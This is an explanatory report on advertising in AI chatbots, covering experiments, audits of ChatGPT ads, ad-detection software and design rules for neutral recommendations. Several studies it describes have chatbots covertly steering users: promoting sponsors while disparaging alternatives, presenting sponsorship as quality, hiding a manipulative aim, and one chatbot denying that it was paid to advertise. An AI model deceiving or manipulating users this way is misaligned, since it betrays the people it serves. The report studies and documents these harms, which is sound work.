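A chatbot can also mention products in passing while it helps with something else. Tang, Sun and colleagues built one that inferred the topic of a conversation and a profile of the user, picked a relevant product at random and worked it into the reply (*GenAI Advertising*, 2024). They had 179 Americans spend about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals and writing cover letters, without knowing that the study was about advertising. About a third saw no ads, a third saw unlabelled ads, and a third saw ads with a blue "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply. Half of each group used GPT-4o and half used the older GPT-3.5.

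*Ads That Talk Back*, Tang and colleagues' presentation of the published study, reports that only 51.7% of the people who had the "Sponsored" link noticed it. Accounts of the study differ on whether two, three or four people clicked it. In the groups with ads, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. One participant saw Coursera and LinkedIn and assumed the chatbot named them because they were popular. Others thought the advertising links were sources.

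Participants rated GPT-4o with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than GPT-4o without ads. Labelling the ads lowered these ratings. Mistaking ads for sources may help explain both results. Each group had only about 30 people, so the differences are uncertain, and participants responded less favourably to GPT-3.5's ads. But on standard tests, adding ads lowered the scores of a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, by about 2.5 points each in general knowledge and coding, and made little difference on four other tests.

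Opinions became more negative once the questionnaire mentioned advertising. Participants called ads in answers intrusive and manipulative, and 22 said the ads or product mentions had reduced their trust in the chatbot. Around 18 people had already brought up the ads with the chatbot during their conversations, often asking it to leave them out. One asked whether it was being paid to advertise and reported that "it said no".

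Respondents in the small survey by Xu and colleagues also worried most about trust and objectivity. One feared hidden ads because people who trust AI "often fail to notice their existence".

The experiment described in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) recorded people's opinions and intentions, such as whether they planned to try the chatbot's meal plan. It did not measure their choices about products, although Tang and Shin write that the ads influenced those choices. Across the whole study, 21 people said they would act on a suggestion, including some who had seen no ads.

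An ad's position also affects how readers judge it. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted a short ad into 258 conversations, either before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. Raters compared two positions at a time on six questions, with the ad either marked as sponsored or unmarked, which produced 18,576 judgments. The researchers converted the comparisons into scores that add up to 1 across the four positions, so equally popular positions would each score 0.25.

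| Position of the ad | Overall preference, unlabelled | Overall preference, labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Early in the answer | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Late in the answer | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| After the answer | 0.28 | 0.36 |

Leaving out ties, an unlabelled ad late in the answer would be expected to beat one before the answer in about 73% of comparisons. This is the late ad's score divided by the sum of the two ads' scores (0.35 ÷ 0.48).

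Raters also said which ad they would click if they had to click one. Among unlabelled ads, the late position that readers liked best scored 0.20 on this question, compared with 0.33 for the position after the answer. An owner that doesn't label its ads therefore has to choose between pleasing readers and getting clicks. Among labelled ads, the position after the answer, where ChatGPT puts its ads, scored highest on both questions.

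Ai and colleagues compared positions only within each set, so their results can't show whether people prefer labelled ads to unlabelled ones. People also had to choose one of two ads, which is weak evidence of whether anyone would click either. The study gives a reason to distrust simulated readers, such as the language model that estimated click rates for neuron auctions. When the researchers gave the same comparisons to eight leading language models, even the most consistent model changed about a quarter of its decisions after the two versions swapped places.

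None of these experiments measured what people buy after seeing a labelled ad box below an unchanged answer. The best evidence on that format is still Kaiser and Schulze's sales data, in which ChatGPT's ads did worse than Google's. The large effect in the book experiment came from a chatbot that argued for the sponsor in its own words, so it doesn't show how well ChatGPT's current ads work.

### Why a label does less in prose

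Newspapers and websites have long carried native advertising, which imitates the articles around it. Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans tested twelve versions of such an ad, varying the label's wording and position. Readers were seven times more likely to recognize the ad if the label contained "advertising" or "sponsored content" than if it used terms like "brand voice" or "presented by", according to the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*.

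In a second experiment, Wojdynski and Evans tracked readers' eyes. Netimperative reports that 40% noticed a label at the top of the page, 60% noticed one at the bottom, and 90% noticed an outlined box in the middle of the story. An experiment described in Boston University's *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News* also found that explicit wording in a prominent format helped. But Wojdynski and Evans found that people who recognized an ad generally thought less well of the brand and the publisher, so both have a reason to prefer a vague label.

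A chatbot's owner can easily adopt the advice on wording, but the advice on placement is harder to apply. A native ad in a newspaper is a whole article, so its beginning and end are clear. In a chatbot's answer, a paragraph may contain one paid sentence among several unpaid ones, or a sponsor may have paid to change its emphasis without adding a sentence. Erickson (2025), in *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads*, imagines a chatbot that remembers a user's fondness for Pepsi and later suggests one. The suggestion could come from the chatbot's memory, from a sponsor or from both. If companies can't technically separate advertising from ordinary recommendations, Erickson sees that as a reason to put ads in banners instead of answers.

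People also copy a chatbot's text elsewhere. In Tang and colleagues' study, the chatbot promoted the design tool Canva in a participant's cover letter by saying the applicant had used it to make classroom materials. An employer reading the letter would not see an ad label shown in the chat window.

Even users who notice a "sponsored" label on an assistant's hotel recommendation learn only that the hotel paid, not which hotel the assistant would have recommended without the payment. Someone who distrusts a sponsored search result can try the next link, but an assistant that recommends only one hotel gives the user no alternative.

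In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, one group read a warning that the chatbot would promote some of the books, and saw "Sponsored" beside those books. This group chose a sponsored book 5.7 percentage points less often than the group without the warning and labels, but the difference could be due to chance. Based on the paper's standard errors, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1. Even a fall of 12 points would undo less than a third of the chatbot's influence. The comparison is also slightly uncertain because the researchers recruited the two groups about two weeks apart.

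The labels marked the sponsored books but did not change how the chatbots talked. The tactics that seemed to work best were the caveats and dull descriptions the chatbots gave the unsponsored books, which had no labels. Some chatbots presented sponsorship as a sign of a book's quality or relevance.

### Telling users what the chatbot is trying to do

More specific disclosure has worked better in an experiment on political opinions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The conversation moved people's attitudes toward the policy by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, and by 13.1 points with a prominent label that identified the chatbot as AI. Nearly everyone remembered the label, but it gave them no new information, since at least 98% of people in every group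 knew they were talking to an AI.

A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its purpose. The shift fell to 6.3 points. These people sent slightly more messages than the group without a label. They argued back more in their own minds and rated the chatbot as more manipulative.

The readers in the book experiment had also learned which books the chatbot was promoting, yet it still persuaded most of them. The British disclosure gave more detail, which may partly explain the difference. It may also be that people came to the policy conversation with an opinion they could keep. Someone choosing a book with a chatbot's help can only fall back on its other suggestions, which it has talked down. Showing shoppers the chatbot's actual sales instructions would help separate these explanations.

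People who had read the chatbot's instructions found the methods of the campaign behind it less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against the campaign. Companies are therefore unlikely to disclose such instructions voluntarily.

Warnings can also appear during a conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) asked 488 Americans to seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money toward risky decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, half of the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw tags on replies that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic and explained the aim it might serve.

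People's beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 toward the chatbot's aim without the warnings and 3.3 points with them. People who saw the warnings also trusted the chatbot's intentions much less, but their intention to follow its advice fell less. Fewer than 5% of their messages confronted the chatbot about its motives, and about 40% showed no resistance, including messages sent before the first warning.

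The result is promising, but the study measured beliefs about everyday advice, not purchases. Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot. Without a comparison group that got the same warnings with an honest chatbot, it is unclear whether the warnings help people tell good advice from bad or just make them suspicious of everything.

The main obstacle is knowing when to warn users. In this experiment, the chatbot chose a tactic before writing each reply, and the warnings were based on that choice. A user's own warning software would have only the text of the conversation. When Smith and colleagues had a language model identify the tactics from the text, its answers matched those of two human readers only slightly more often than chance. The two humans agreed only moderately with each other.

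### Software that looks for ads

Product promotions in a text are easier to detect than manipulation in general. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) tested several ad-detection programs on answers from AI search tools. Language models had inserted ads into some of the answers. No public collection of real ads of this kind was available for training.

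The programs detect ads in different ways. A sentence classifier takes two sentences at a time and estimates whether the second would follow the first in an answer without ads. A token classifier labels each word, or part of a word, as a product's name, an advertiser's name, other advertising text or none of these. A random forest, which is much simpler, checks which words occur in a sentence and combines the votes of many small decision trees to classify the sentence as an ad or not.

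Heineking and colleagues then imitated advertisers trying to escape detection by having newer language models write ads in other styles, without retraining the detectors. Conspicuous, emotional ads were generally the easiest to find. Most of the detectors had the most trouble with covert ads that gave the reader practical reasons to buy.

| Detector | Ads found, original style | Ads found, covert and practical, newer models |
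|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, token classifier | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| BERT, token classifier | 98.3% | 90.5% |
| MiniLM, sentence classifier | 93.8% | 62.7% |
| Random forest | 91.4% | 43.0% |

The best detector performed almost as well after the change, but the random forest, which is light enough to run on a phone, missed more than half of the new ads.

False alarms would matter more in ordinary use than in the test, where 31% of the answers contained an ad. The best detector wrongly flagged about 10 of the 4,316 answers without one. If only 1,000 of 100,000 answers contained ads, a detector with the same error rates would find 998 of them and raise a little over 200 false alarms, so nearly one alarm in five would be wrong. About 85% of the random forest's alarms would be wrong.

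These programs detect promotional writing but have no information about whether anyone paid for it. They could flag an enthusiastic but unpaid recommendation and miss an answer that leaves out a sponsor's competitor, because that answer may contain no promotional words.

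## How outsiders test for steering

Outsiders can rarely tell from the wording of a single answer whether money changed it, so they test for steering by comparing many answers or feeds collected under different conditions. Some methods capture what real users see but give the researcher little control over the conditions, while others allow close control but test something that ordinary users never see.

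### Ways of collecting the evidence

The most realistic evidence comes from real users who donate their data. They can install a browser extension that records their feed, or let researchers capture what an app sends to their phone. But Morosini and colleagues point out that volunteers are expensive to recruit and have tastes and histories that researchers can't fully observe. If richer volunteers see fewer ads than poorer ones, the reason could be their income or the subjects they ask about.

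In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run the accounts themselves, so they can make two accounts differ in only one respect. Sabri, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *From Scroll to Sale*, ran 56 automated accounts on TikTok in March and April 2026 and recorded 80,169 videos, of which 30% were ads. One part of the study used phone price as a proxy for the owner's income, with 12 phones that cost between $80 and about $1,000. The most expensive phone had the smallest share of ads, and the cheapest received the largest discounts. The researchers ran every setting on two identical accounts to see how much two feeds differ by chance, and ran many accounts at once so that a seasonal sale would affect them all.

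An account's behaviour can also change how many ads it gets. In the other part of the study, ads made up 29.4% of videos overall but up to 37.6% for accounts that liked or shared posts. If the "poor" accounts in an audit happened to like more videos, the auditor could mistake an effect of liking for an effect of income.

Platforms can also interfere with sock puppets. Sabri and colleagues had to drop a planned test of the effect of following other users because TikTok blocked the device from following anyone. They saved screenshots of the videos instead of links because TikTok provides links only through its share button, and pressing it might have changed what the accounts saw next.

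Most sock puppets follow a simple script, such as liking one video in ten at random. Morosini and colleagues instead used a language model to run their accounts on X. Within each group, the accounts shared the same written description of a person but gave X different ages, genders or locations. If accounts based on the same progressive voter see different posts when the stated age is 55 instead of 25, the stated age must be the cause, because the instructions behind their behaviour are identical.

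Changing these details made little difference on average across all 14 descriptions. But within individual descriptions, significant effects appeared about twice as often as expected by chance, and they went in different directions. An audit that reports only the average could miss that a platform treats some groups differently. An auditor could use the same design to test advertising in a chatbot, by keeping the shopper's questions fixed and varying only the address.

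For chatbots, an auditor also has to choose between the consumer app and the API. API queries are cheap, and the auditor can pick the model and fix its settings. But the API leaves out parts of the product, such as the app's own system prompt, the user's stored memories and the ads. To test those, the auditor has to scrape the app, using software that operates it in a browser and saves each page. In a test that the Star-Telegram published, a company called Floodlight typed questions the way people write to ChatGPT, with details such as a podiatrist's advice about arch support. It counted an ad only if it appeared in both the page's code and a screenshot.

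Platforms' own experiments provide the strongest evidence, because only a platform can turn off its ranking rule or ad system for a random group of users. Morosini and colleagues note that such experiments are rare and depend on platforms' willingness to run them.

### Who sees ads in ChatGPT

On August 5, 2026, Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa released *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, which they describe as the first empirical study of ads in a large language model's consumer interface. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they used neighbourhood characteristics to create 91 sock-puppet accounts representing people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups. They ran more than 127,000 conversations using 335 prompts and received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers.

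The ads were clearly separate from the text of the answers, as OpenAI had promised. Most promoted a company rather than a particular product, and about 57% of the ads came from retailers and information businesses. These findings confirm where the ads appear, but finding out whether advertisers were treated more favorably in the answers would require comparing the answers themselves.

Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to receive ads, whatever their race. The odds ratio was 0.98 for each additional $1,000 of median household income, which means that every $1,000 multiplies the odds of seeing an ad by 0.98. That looks tiny, but it compounds over a gap of $50,000:

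0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

If an account from a $40,000 neighbourhood saw ads in 4% of its conversations, a similar account from a $90,000 neighbourhood would see them in about 1.5%. This estimate is sensitive to rounding because any ratio between 0.975 and 0.985 rounds to 0.98, so the multiplier for a $50,000 gap could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.47 before allowing for sampling error. The calculation also assumes an extra $1,000 matters equally at every income level.

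Lurie and colleagues found no significant relationship between race and ads, but they warn that their sample was too small to be conclusive. The sample for income is also smaller than it looks, because an account's income doesn't change from one conversation to the next. The comparison therefore depends more on the 91 accounts than on the 127,000 conversations.

The audit doesn't show what caused the income gap. The richer and poorer accounts may have had somewhat different conversations, and the chance of an ad depends heavily on the question. *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising*, by the marketing company Evertune, reports that ads appeared in 72% of answers to prompts with phrases such as "where to buy" or "under $300". SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* gives about 26% for a broader set of commercial prompts. In Lurie and colleagues' audit, as cited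 by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the highest rate was 10 to 14% of sessions, for questions that asked for a product recommendation.

Advertisers may also have aimed at poorer areas, as a discount shop might. They can now upload customer lists, but these are an unlikely cause because few shops would have the details of a newly invented person. OpenAI's system may predict more clicks from some neighbourhoods than from others. OpenAI could also be showing richer users fewer ads because they are more likely to buy a subscription, but there is no direct evidence for this.

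The TikTok audit found a similar pattern, with the fewest ads on the most expensive phone. TikTok lets advertisers select users by the price of their device, so advertisers' choices may explain this result. The similarity between the two audits makes it somewhat more plausible that the cause lies in the wider advertising market, but a phone's price and a neighbourhood's income are different signals, and neither audit included data on advertisers' bids.

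### What shoppers see and what the API returns

To study the advice itself, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues gathered 2,528 real requests for commercial advice from two public collections of chatbot conversations and selected 117 about physical products. In September 2026 they sent each request three times through each of five interfaces: ChatGPT's website and API, Gemini's website and API, and Google Search with its AI Overviews. Of the 1,755 attempts, 1,536 produced an answer, and most of the rest were Google searches without a usable AI Overview.

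They sent every question from the Netherlands and used new browser profiles for the two chatbots so that earlier conversations couldn't affect the answers. As soon as a chatbot's website had answered, their software sent the same question to its API, typically within a fifth of a second. A change on the web is therefore unlikely to explain a difference between the website's answer and the API's.

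The table compares the three consumer products. The first three rows cover answers that named a product or brand, and the last two show how much the answers overlapped when the researchers repeated a question.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated a preference in the first person | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Called a product the best | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Asked the user a question | 82% | 94% | 97% |
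| Overlap in products between repeats | 17.8% | 28.7% | 42.1% |
| Overlap in source websites between repeats | 26.0% | 29.8% | 45.9% |

ChatGPT was much more likely to write something like "my pick right now is" before naming a phone. A first-person recommendation sounds like a friend's advice, which could make any steering more effective, but it isn't evidence of steering.

The researchers calculated overlap by dividing the number of items that two answers shared by the total number of distinct items in the two answers. If two answers each cite three websites and have one in common, the overlap is one in five, or 20%. The figures for products are somewhat too low, because the software counted "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" as different products. Even so, someone who asks ChatGPT the same question twice will often get a largely different list.

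When ChatGPT and Gemini answered the same question, the sites they cited overlapped by 5.4% on average, and in 76.7% of comparisons they shared none. The sites cited by ChatGPT's website and by its API overlapped by only 12.0%, with none in common in 60.9% of the pairs. For Gemini, the overlap between website and API was 14.8%.

Randomness accounts for part of this, since two answers to the same request on ChatGPT's website overlapped by only 26.0%. But the API is also not a good substitute for the website, because a website answer and an API answer overlapped less than half as much as two website answers did, even though the researchers sent the website and API requests almost simultaneously and left hours between repeats.

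The gap can also create a false impression of self-preferencing. Gemini was 44.4 percentage points more likely to cite YouTube through the API than on its website. An auditor who used only the API would have found a strong preference for YouTube that visitors to the website hardly encountered. With ChatGPT, manufacturers such as Nvidia and Asus appeared more often through the API, and technology magazines appeared more often on the website. As noted earlier, ChatGPT also cited Axel Springer's newspapers far more on its website than through the API, the reverse of Gemini's pattern with YouTube.

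Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues can't say why the results differ. ChatGPT's website didn't disclose which model was answering. When they asked, the chatbot named the model they were using through the API, but they couldn't verify this. The website and the API may also use different search settings or system prompts.

The API gives auditors some information that the website doesn't show. For each question, ChatGPT's API listed about 37 pages found by its search, and the answer cited about 3 of them. If a shop's page is never on that list, the search step excluded it, and if it is on the list but not in the answer, it was dropped at a later step. This helps auditors work out where a bias arises, provided they have first confirmed on the website that it exists.

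The researchers used the chatbots without logging in, but OpenAI had introduced its ads for logged-in users. They also didn't compare advertisers with other brands. Their audit therefore describes the advice shoppers received but doesn't test whether advertising changed it.

### A test of answer independence

To test OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence answers, researchers could ask the same shopping questions on accounts with and without ads, before and after a brand begins to advertise, and count how often ChatGPT recommends the brand. Suppose the results for a mattress company look like this:

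| Share of answers that recommend the brand | Before it advertises | After it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts with ads | 30% | 36% |
| Accounts without ads | 30% | 33% |

The brand gained 6 percentage points on accounts with ads and 3 points on the others. The estimated effect is the difference between these gains, 3 points. The accounts without ads are necessary because companies often start advertising when they launch a new product. Good reviews of the new mattress could increase its recommendations on both groups of accounts, even if OpenAI did nothing to favor it.

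Both sets of accounts should be on the Free plan, where users could refuse ads. Go subscribers had no such choice, according to Search Engine World's *OpenAI Starts Showing Ads in ChatGPT, a New Frontier for Paid Search*. If researchers compared free accounts with expensive subscriptions, any difference could come from the models or features that subscribers get.

This design could not detect whether OpenAI favoured advertisers in the search index that all its users share, because recommendations would rise equally on both sets of accounts and the estimated effect would be zero. Researchers should therefore also track similar brands that did not start to advertise. If recommendations rise on both sets of accounts for the advertiser but not for the similar brands, that is a reason for suspicion, although a successful product launch would produce the same pattern.

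The mattress company could solve this problem by letting researchers toss a coin every two weeks to decide whether it advertises in ChatGPT during the next two, while keeping the rest of its marketing unchanged. Over enough periods, product launches and reviews would fall about equally into the weeks with and without ads. But a bias that enters through training would change too slowly for this test to detect. Outsiders can also buy ads themselves, as 404 Media did, though a small purchase might not attract the favours that a large customer could get.

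### How many answers the test needs

Because ChatGPT's answers vary so much, the test needs a large sample. Take the simplest comparison first, between one group of answers in which the brand should appear 30% of the time and another in which advertising may have raised this to 33%. The standard formula for the number of answers in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.33 × 0.67) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 3,800

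The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The second bracket measures how much yes-or-no results vary by chance. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so smaller effects take many more answers to detect. A rise from 30% to 40% would take about 350 answers per group, while a rise from 30% to 31% would take about 33,000.

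The full test in the table needs more answers because all four percentages are uncertain. Detecting an effect of 3 percentage points would take about 7,600 answers in each of the four groups, or about 30,000 in total. Outsiders can collect that many. Lurie and colleagues collected four times as many conversations, and Evertune ran almost 4,000 different prompts a day for four weeks and received more than 230,000 ads.

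The formula also assumes that the answers are independent, and answers from the same account usually aren't. Suppose 1% of the variation in recommendations comes from lasting differences between accounts, such as location or the model version OpenAI assigned them. Then 3,800 answers from 20 accounts contain as much information as about 1,300 independent answers, while 3,800 answers from 380 accounts contain as much as about 3,500. An auditor therefore learns more by adding accounts than by asking more questions on each one.

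The questions need to vary for a similar reason. Asking "What is the best mattress?" 3,800 times would give a precise measure of ChatGPT's answers to that question but reveal little about what it tells someone with back pain. Researchers should also decide in advance which brands to test. If they test 100 brands separately, about five will appear to benefit from advertising by chance alone. Pooling many brands into one estimate avoids this problem, and because OpenAI has tens of thousands of advertisers, researchers have plenty of dates when a brand started advertising.

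### What could spoil the result

Changes to ChatGPT itself can easily mislead anyone comparing its answers over time. Seer Interactive's *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads* reports that the visibility of brands in ChatGPT began to shift on December 1, 2025, before OpenAI announced its ads on January 16, 2026. Seer, a marketing agency, called the shift a "smoking gun", but an ordinary update to the model or its search system could have caused it. Without a comparison to brands or accounts that the ads couldn't have affected, the timing is weak evidence that the shift was connected to ads.

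If researchers run accounts with and without ads at the same time, an update that reaches everyone at once can't explain a difference between the two groups. But OpenAI can also give an update to only some users, as it did when it tried out versions of GPT-4o, and that update might reach more accounts in one group than in the other. The researchers should therefore choose at random which accounts refuse ads, and use enough accounts that such an update is likely to reach a similar share of each group.

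Because ChatGPT personalizes its answers, testers have to compromise between comparability and realism. New accounts with no memories or past chats are easy to compare, but most real users have a history. If OpenAI steered people gradually, using what ChatGPT remembers about them, tests with new accounts would miss it. Giving every account the same history makes the test more realistic, but the histories will diverge as ChatGPT gives different answers.

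Researchers also have to decide what counts as a recommendation. After a brand starts advertising, an assistant could mention it just as often as before but move it from third place to first, or praise it more warmly. A test that counts only brand names would miss both changes.

### Has anyone run it?

No one seems to have published this before-and-after test for ChatGPT. The closest result is from SE Ranking, a company that sells search-marketing tools. In 96.37% of cases where an ad appeared, the advertiser was not among the sources the answer cited. This suggests that advertisers aren't routinely cited when their ads appear.

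ChatGPT cited the advertiser as a source in 3.63% of the answers, but this doesn't show that the answers are independent of advertising, because the comparison has no baseline. If ChatGPT would have cited the same companies in 2% of these answers without advertising, 3.63% would be a large increase. ChatGPT can also recommend a brand without citing its website. About one ad in seven was unrelated to the subject of the prompt, so nobody would expect the answer to cite those advertisers.

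Kaiser and Schulze's before-and-after comparison measured visits to shops, not what ChatGPT recommended. Laboratory tests of sponsorship have measured what assistants recommend, but the researchers wrote the assistants' instructions.

OpenAI reported in the spring of 2026 that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but those measures don't show whether ads change what ChatGPT recommends. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, people rated GPT-4o as more credible when it put unlabelled ads in its answers, so users' trust could stay high even if advertising did change ChatGPT's recommendations.

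### The records that would settle it

OpenAI could answer the question much more easily than outsiders, because it knows when each campaign began and which accounts could see it. With more than a billion weekly users, it could detect effects far smaller than 3 points. If it has kept a random group of users without ads, it could directly compare the answers they receive with everyone else's.

The company's records would also show how ads might have influenced an answer. A log of everything the model received before answering, including the system prompt, stored memories and search results, would show whether any of it identified advertisers. The search system's code and settings would show whether ad spending affects a page's rank. These records could rule out the most direct ways for an ad to influence an answer.

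Training is harder to check. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* argues that without access to a model's training data and fine-tuning, users can't find out whether it subtly favours a product. An auditor would need to see which reward signals OpenAI used and whether any depended on ad clicks or revenue. The auditor would also need records of release decisions, because choosing between models by their ad revenue could introduce a bias that doesn't appear in any prompt or code.

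European law now provides for independent audits of ChatGPT and for researchers' access to its data, but an auditor would still need the right records. The auditor could draw a random sample of shopping questions and ask OpenAI to run them through the exact system it uses for the public, once as normal and once with all information about advertisers removed. Any consistent difference between the two sets of answers would be steering in the strict sense. To check for bias from training, OpenAI would also have to run the questions on versions of the model that it had trained or selected without advertising data, if it had kept any.

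## Design rules meant to keep recommendations neutral

An audit can only find steering that has already happened. Companies and researchers have also proposed rules for building recommender systems and assistants so that the owner's income is less likely to affect what they recommend. Most of these rules stop one kind of steering and do little about the others.

### Keeping revenue away from the model

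A full separation rule would keep anything that identifies advertisers out of what the model reads before answering. It would also bar developers from using revenue figures to train the model or choose between versions of it. Withholding advertisers' identities would rule out instructions to promote sponsors, which had by far the largest effect in the book experiment. OpenAI says it already keeps ads separate from ChatGPT's answers.

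Keeping ads from influencing an assistant's answers is harder than displaying them separately. Suppose a company trains two new versions of its assistant without any advertising data and tries both on free users. When people ask about poor sleep, version A mostly discusses habits, while version B mentions mattresses and supplements a little more often. Overall, 10% of A's conversations and 13% of B's turn to something an advertiser sells. If each of these conversations earns 2 cents from ads, A brings in $2 per 1,000 conversations and B brings in $2.60. A company that releases whichever version earns more will choose B, even though the ads stay in their own box and the model has no information about them.

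The effect also accumulates. Suppose the commercial share of each new version varies by chance around that of the version before it, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Choosing the higher of two such versions would raise the share by about 0.56 points on average. Ten releases chosen this way would raise it from 10% to almost 16%, even if nobody had decided that the assistant should talk more about products. Selection could also favour particular companies, if a version that happens to describe big advertisers favourably gets more clicks on their ads.

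A company can truthfully say that revenue isn't in its ranking formula while using revenue to decide what to launch, so a neutrality rule would have to cover more than the formula. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, distinguish four levels at which a platform can pursue a goal. The highest level is company-wide goals, such as revenue or the number of daily users. The second is team goals, which a platform measures over 6 to 12 months against a group of users who didn't get the new features. The third is launch tests, which typically run for a week or two, and the fourth is the ranking formula itself.

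A serious rule separating recommendations from revenue would cover launch decisions, and probably the bonuses of the people who make them. Executives would still care about revenue because the company has to pay its bills, so staff who can't see revenue figures may pursue something correlated with revenue, such as longer conversations.

### Ranking on something other than engagement

Changing what the system tries to maximize addresses that problem more directly. The main alternatives are quality scores, which rate a post without regard to who is viewing it, and users' survey answers about particular posts. The review by Cunningham and colleagues came out of a one-day workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. It draws on experience that companies rarely publish, so outsiders can't check some of its claims.

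Simply returning to chronological order has drawbacks. In experiments in 2020, it cut the time people spent on Facebook by 20% and on Instagram by 10%. It also increased the share of untrustworthy content they saw, by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, because the normal ranking included some penalties for low-quality content.

Adding quality scores looks better, at least for a patient company. When YouTube demoted videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above the comparison group's. Facebook did roughly the reverse by removing some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. Their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. A two-week launch test could have led both companies to the wrong decision.

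Surveys are a more direct way to learn what people want, and five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using them. Few people answer, so platforms train models to predict everyone else's answers. The predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 with people's real answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation. They can still be useful across millions of posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political content partly by whether it expected users to find a post worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

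The company also chooses the question, and small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers tracked other measures of misinformation. That may have been a good reason, but a company could also pick a question because its answers track revenue.

Approval across opposed groups is harder to game in this way. Suppose 90% of left-wing readers and 10% of right-wing readers approve of post A, while 55% and 45% approve of post B. Average approval is 50% for both. A ranking that multiplies the two rates gives A a score of 0.09 and B a score of about 0.25, so B comes first. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook study in which comments that drew engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality. Twitter's Community Notes,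 which add context to posts, use a similar principle. But the rule requires dividing users into groups in a way that is relevant to the choice, and there is no obvious way to do this for hotels or mattresses. It can also rank a true statement low because one side dislikes it.

More recent trials suggest that these methods are worth trying but unlikely to achieve much. The tiny effect on polarization in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge fits the review's earlier conclusion that ranking changes usually move such broad outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Cunningham and colleagues present non-engagement signals largely as a way to retain more users. If they are right, companies have a commercial reason to adopt signals that improve retention, but not signals that benefit users while reducing retention.

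For chatbots, the equivalent rule is to keep session length and return visits out of the training reward. That would remove the incentive to end an answer with a teaser. It wouldn't have prevented the flattering GPT-4o update, in which OpenAI rewarded answers that users liked. People can like an answer at first and think worse of it later. A company could ask users a week later whether the advice helped, although few would probably reply.

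None of these objectives prevents commissions from influencing recommendations. A travel site could rank hotels by what guests say in surveys and then raise the scores of hotels that pay it a commission.

### An assistant without ads

Anthropic has chosen to keep ads out of Claude. In *Claude is a space to think* (February 2026), the company promises that users won't see sponsored links next to their conversations, advertisers won't influence Claude's answers, and Claude won't include product placements users didn't ask for.

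One of Anthropic's reasons is that people tell an assistant more than they would type into a search box. The company found that an appreciable portion of conversations with Claude were sensitive or deeply personal. It also argues that developers don't yet understand well how the goals they set for a model affect its behaviour, so a commercial goal could have effects that nobody predicted. The drift in the example of the two versions would be one such effect.

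The other reasons are about incentives. A company that puts ads in a separate box still earns more by keeping people in the app, even though the most useful conversation may be a short one. Companies also tend to expand advertising once their revenue targets depend on it. OpenAI has relaxed its early limits on ads, which gives this argument some support, although the ads have stayed outside the text of ChatGPT's answers.

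Anthropic's promise rules out paid placement and removes the motive to prolong conversations to show more ads. But a company that sells subscriptions still benefits when people come back, and it can still favour its own products. Anthropic also wants Claude to handle purchases and bookings, on the principle that the user should initiate any dealings with outside companies. The post doesn't rule out commissions on those purchases, although it lists business contracts and subscriptions as the company's sources of revenue. The promise covers only Anthropic's own users. A booking site that builds its assistant on Claude writes its own instructions, and in the flight experiments Claude 4.5 Opus sometimes favoured the sponsor when told to.

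The main objection is that somebody has to pay for free users. Sam Altman responded to Anthropic in February by calling Claude an expensive product for rich people and saying that OpenAI wanted to reach the billions who can't pay for a subscription. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, likewise says that AI should be "freely available". Anthropic acknowledges that its choice has drawbacks and that other companies might reasonably choose differently. It probably also gives up less than OpenAI would, because it focuses on businesses and developers.

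The economic model by Ji and colleagues supports Altman's point that ads can widen access. But they also cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants, in which 27% said they would be less willing to use personalization if ads were introduced. Less personalization could make the assistant's advice less useful to them.

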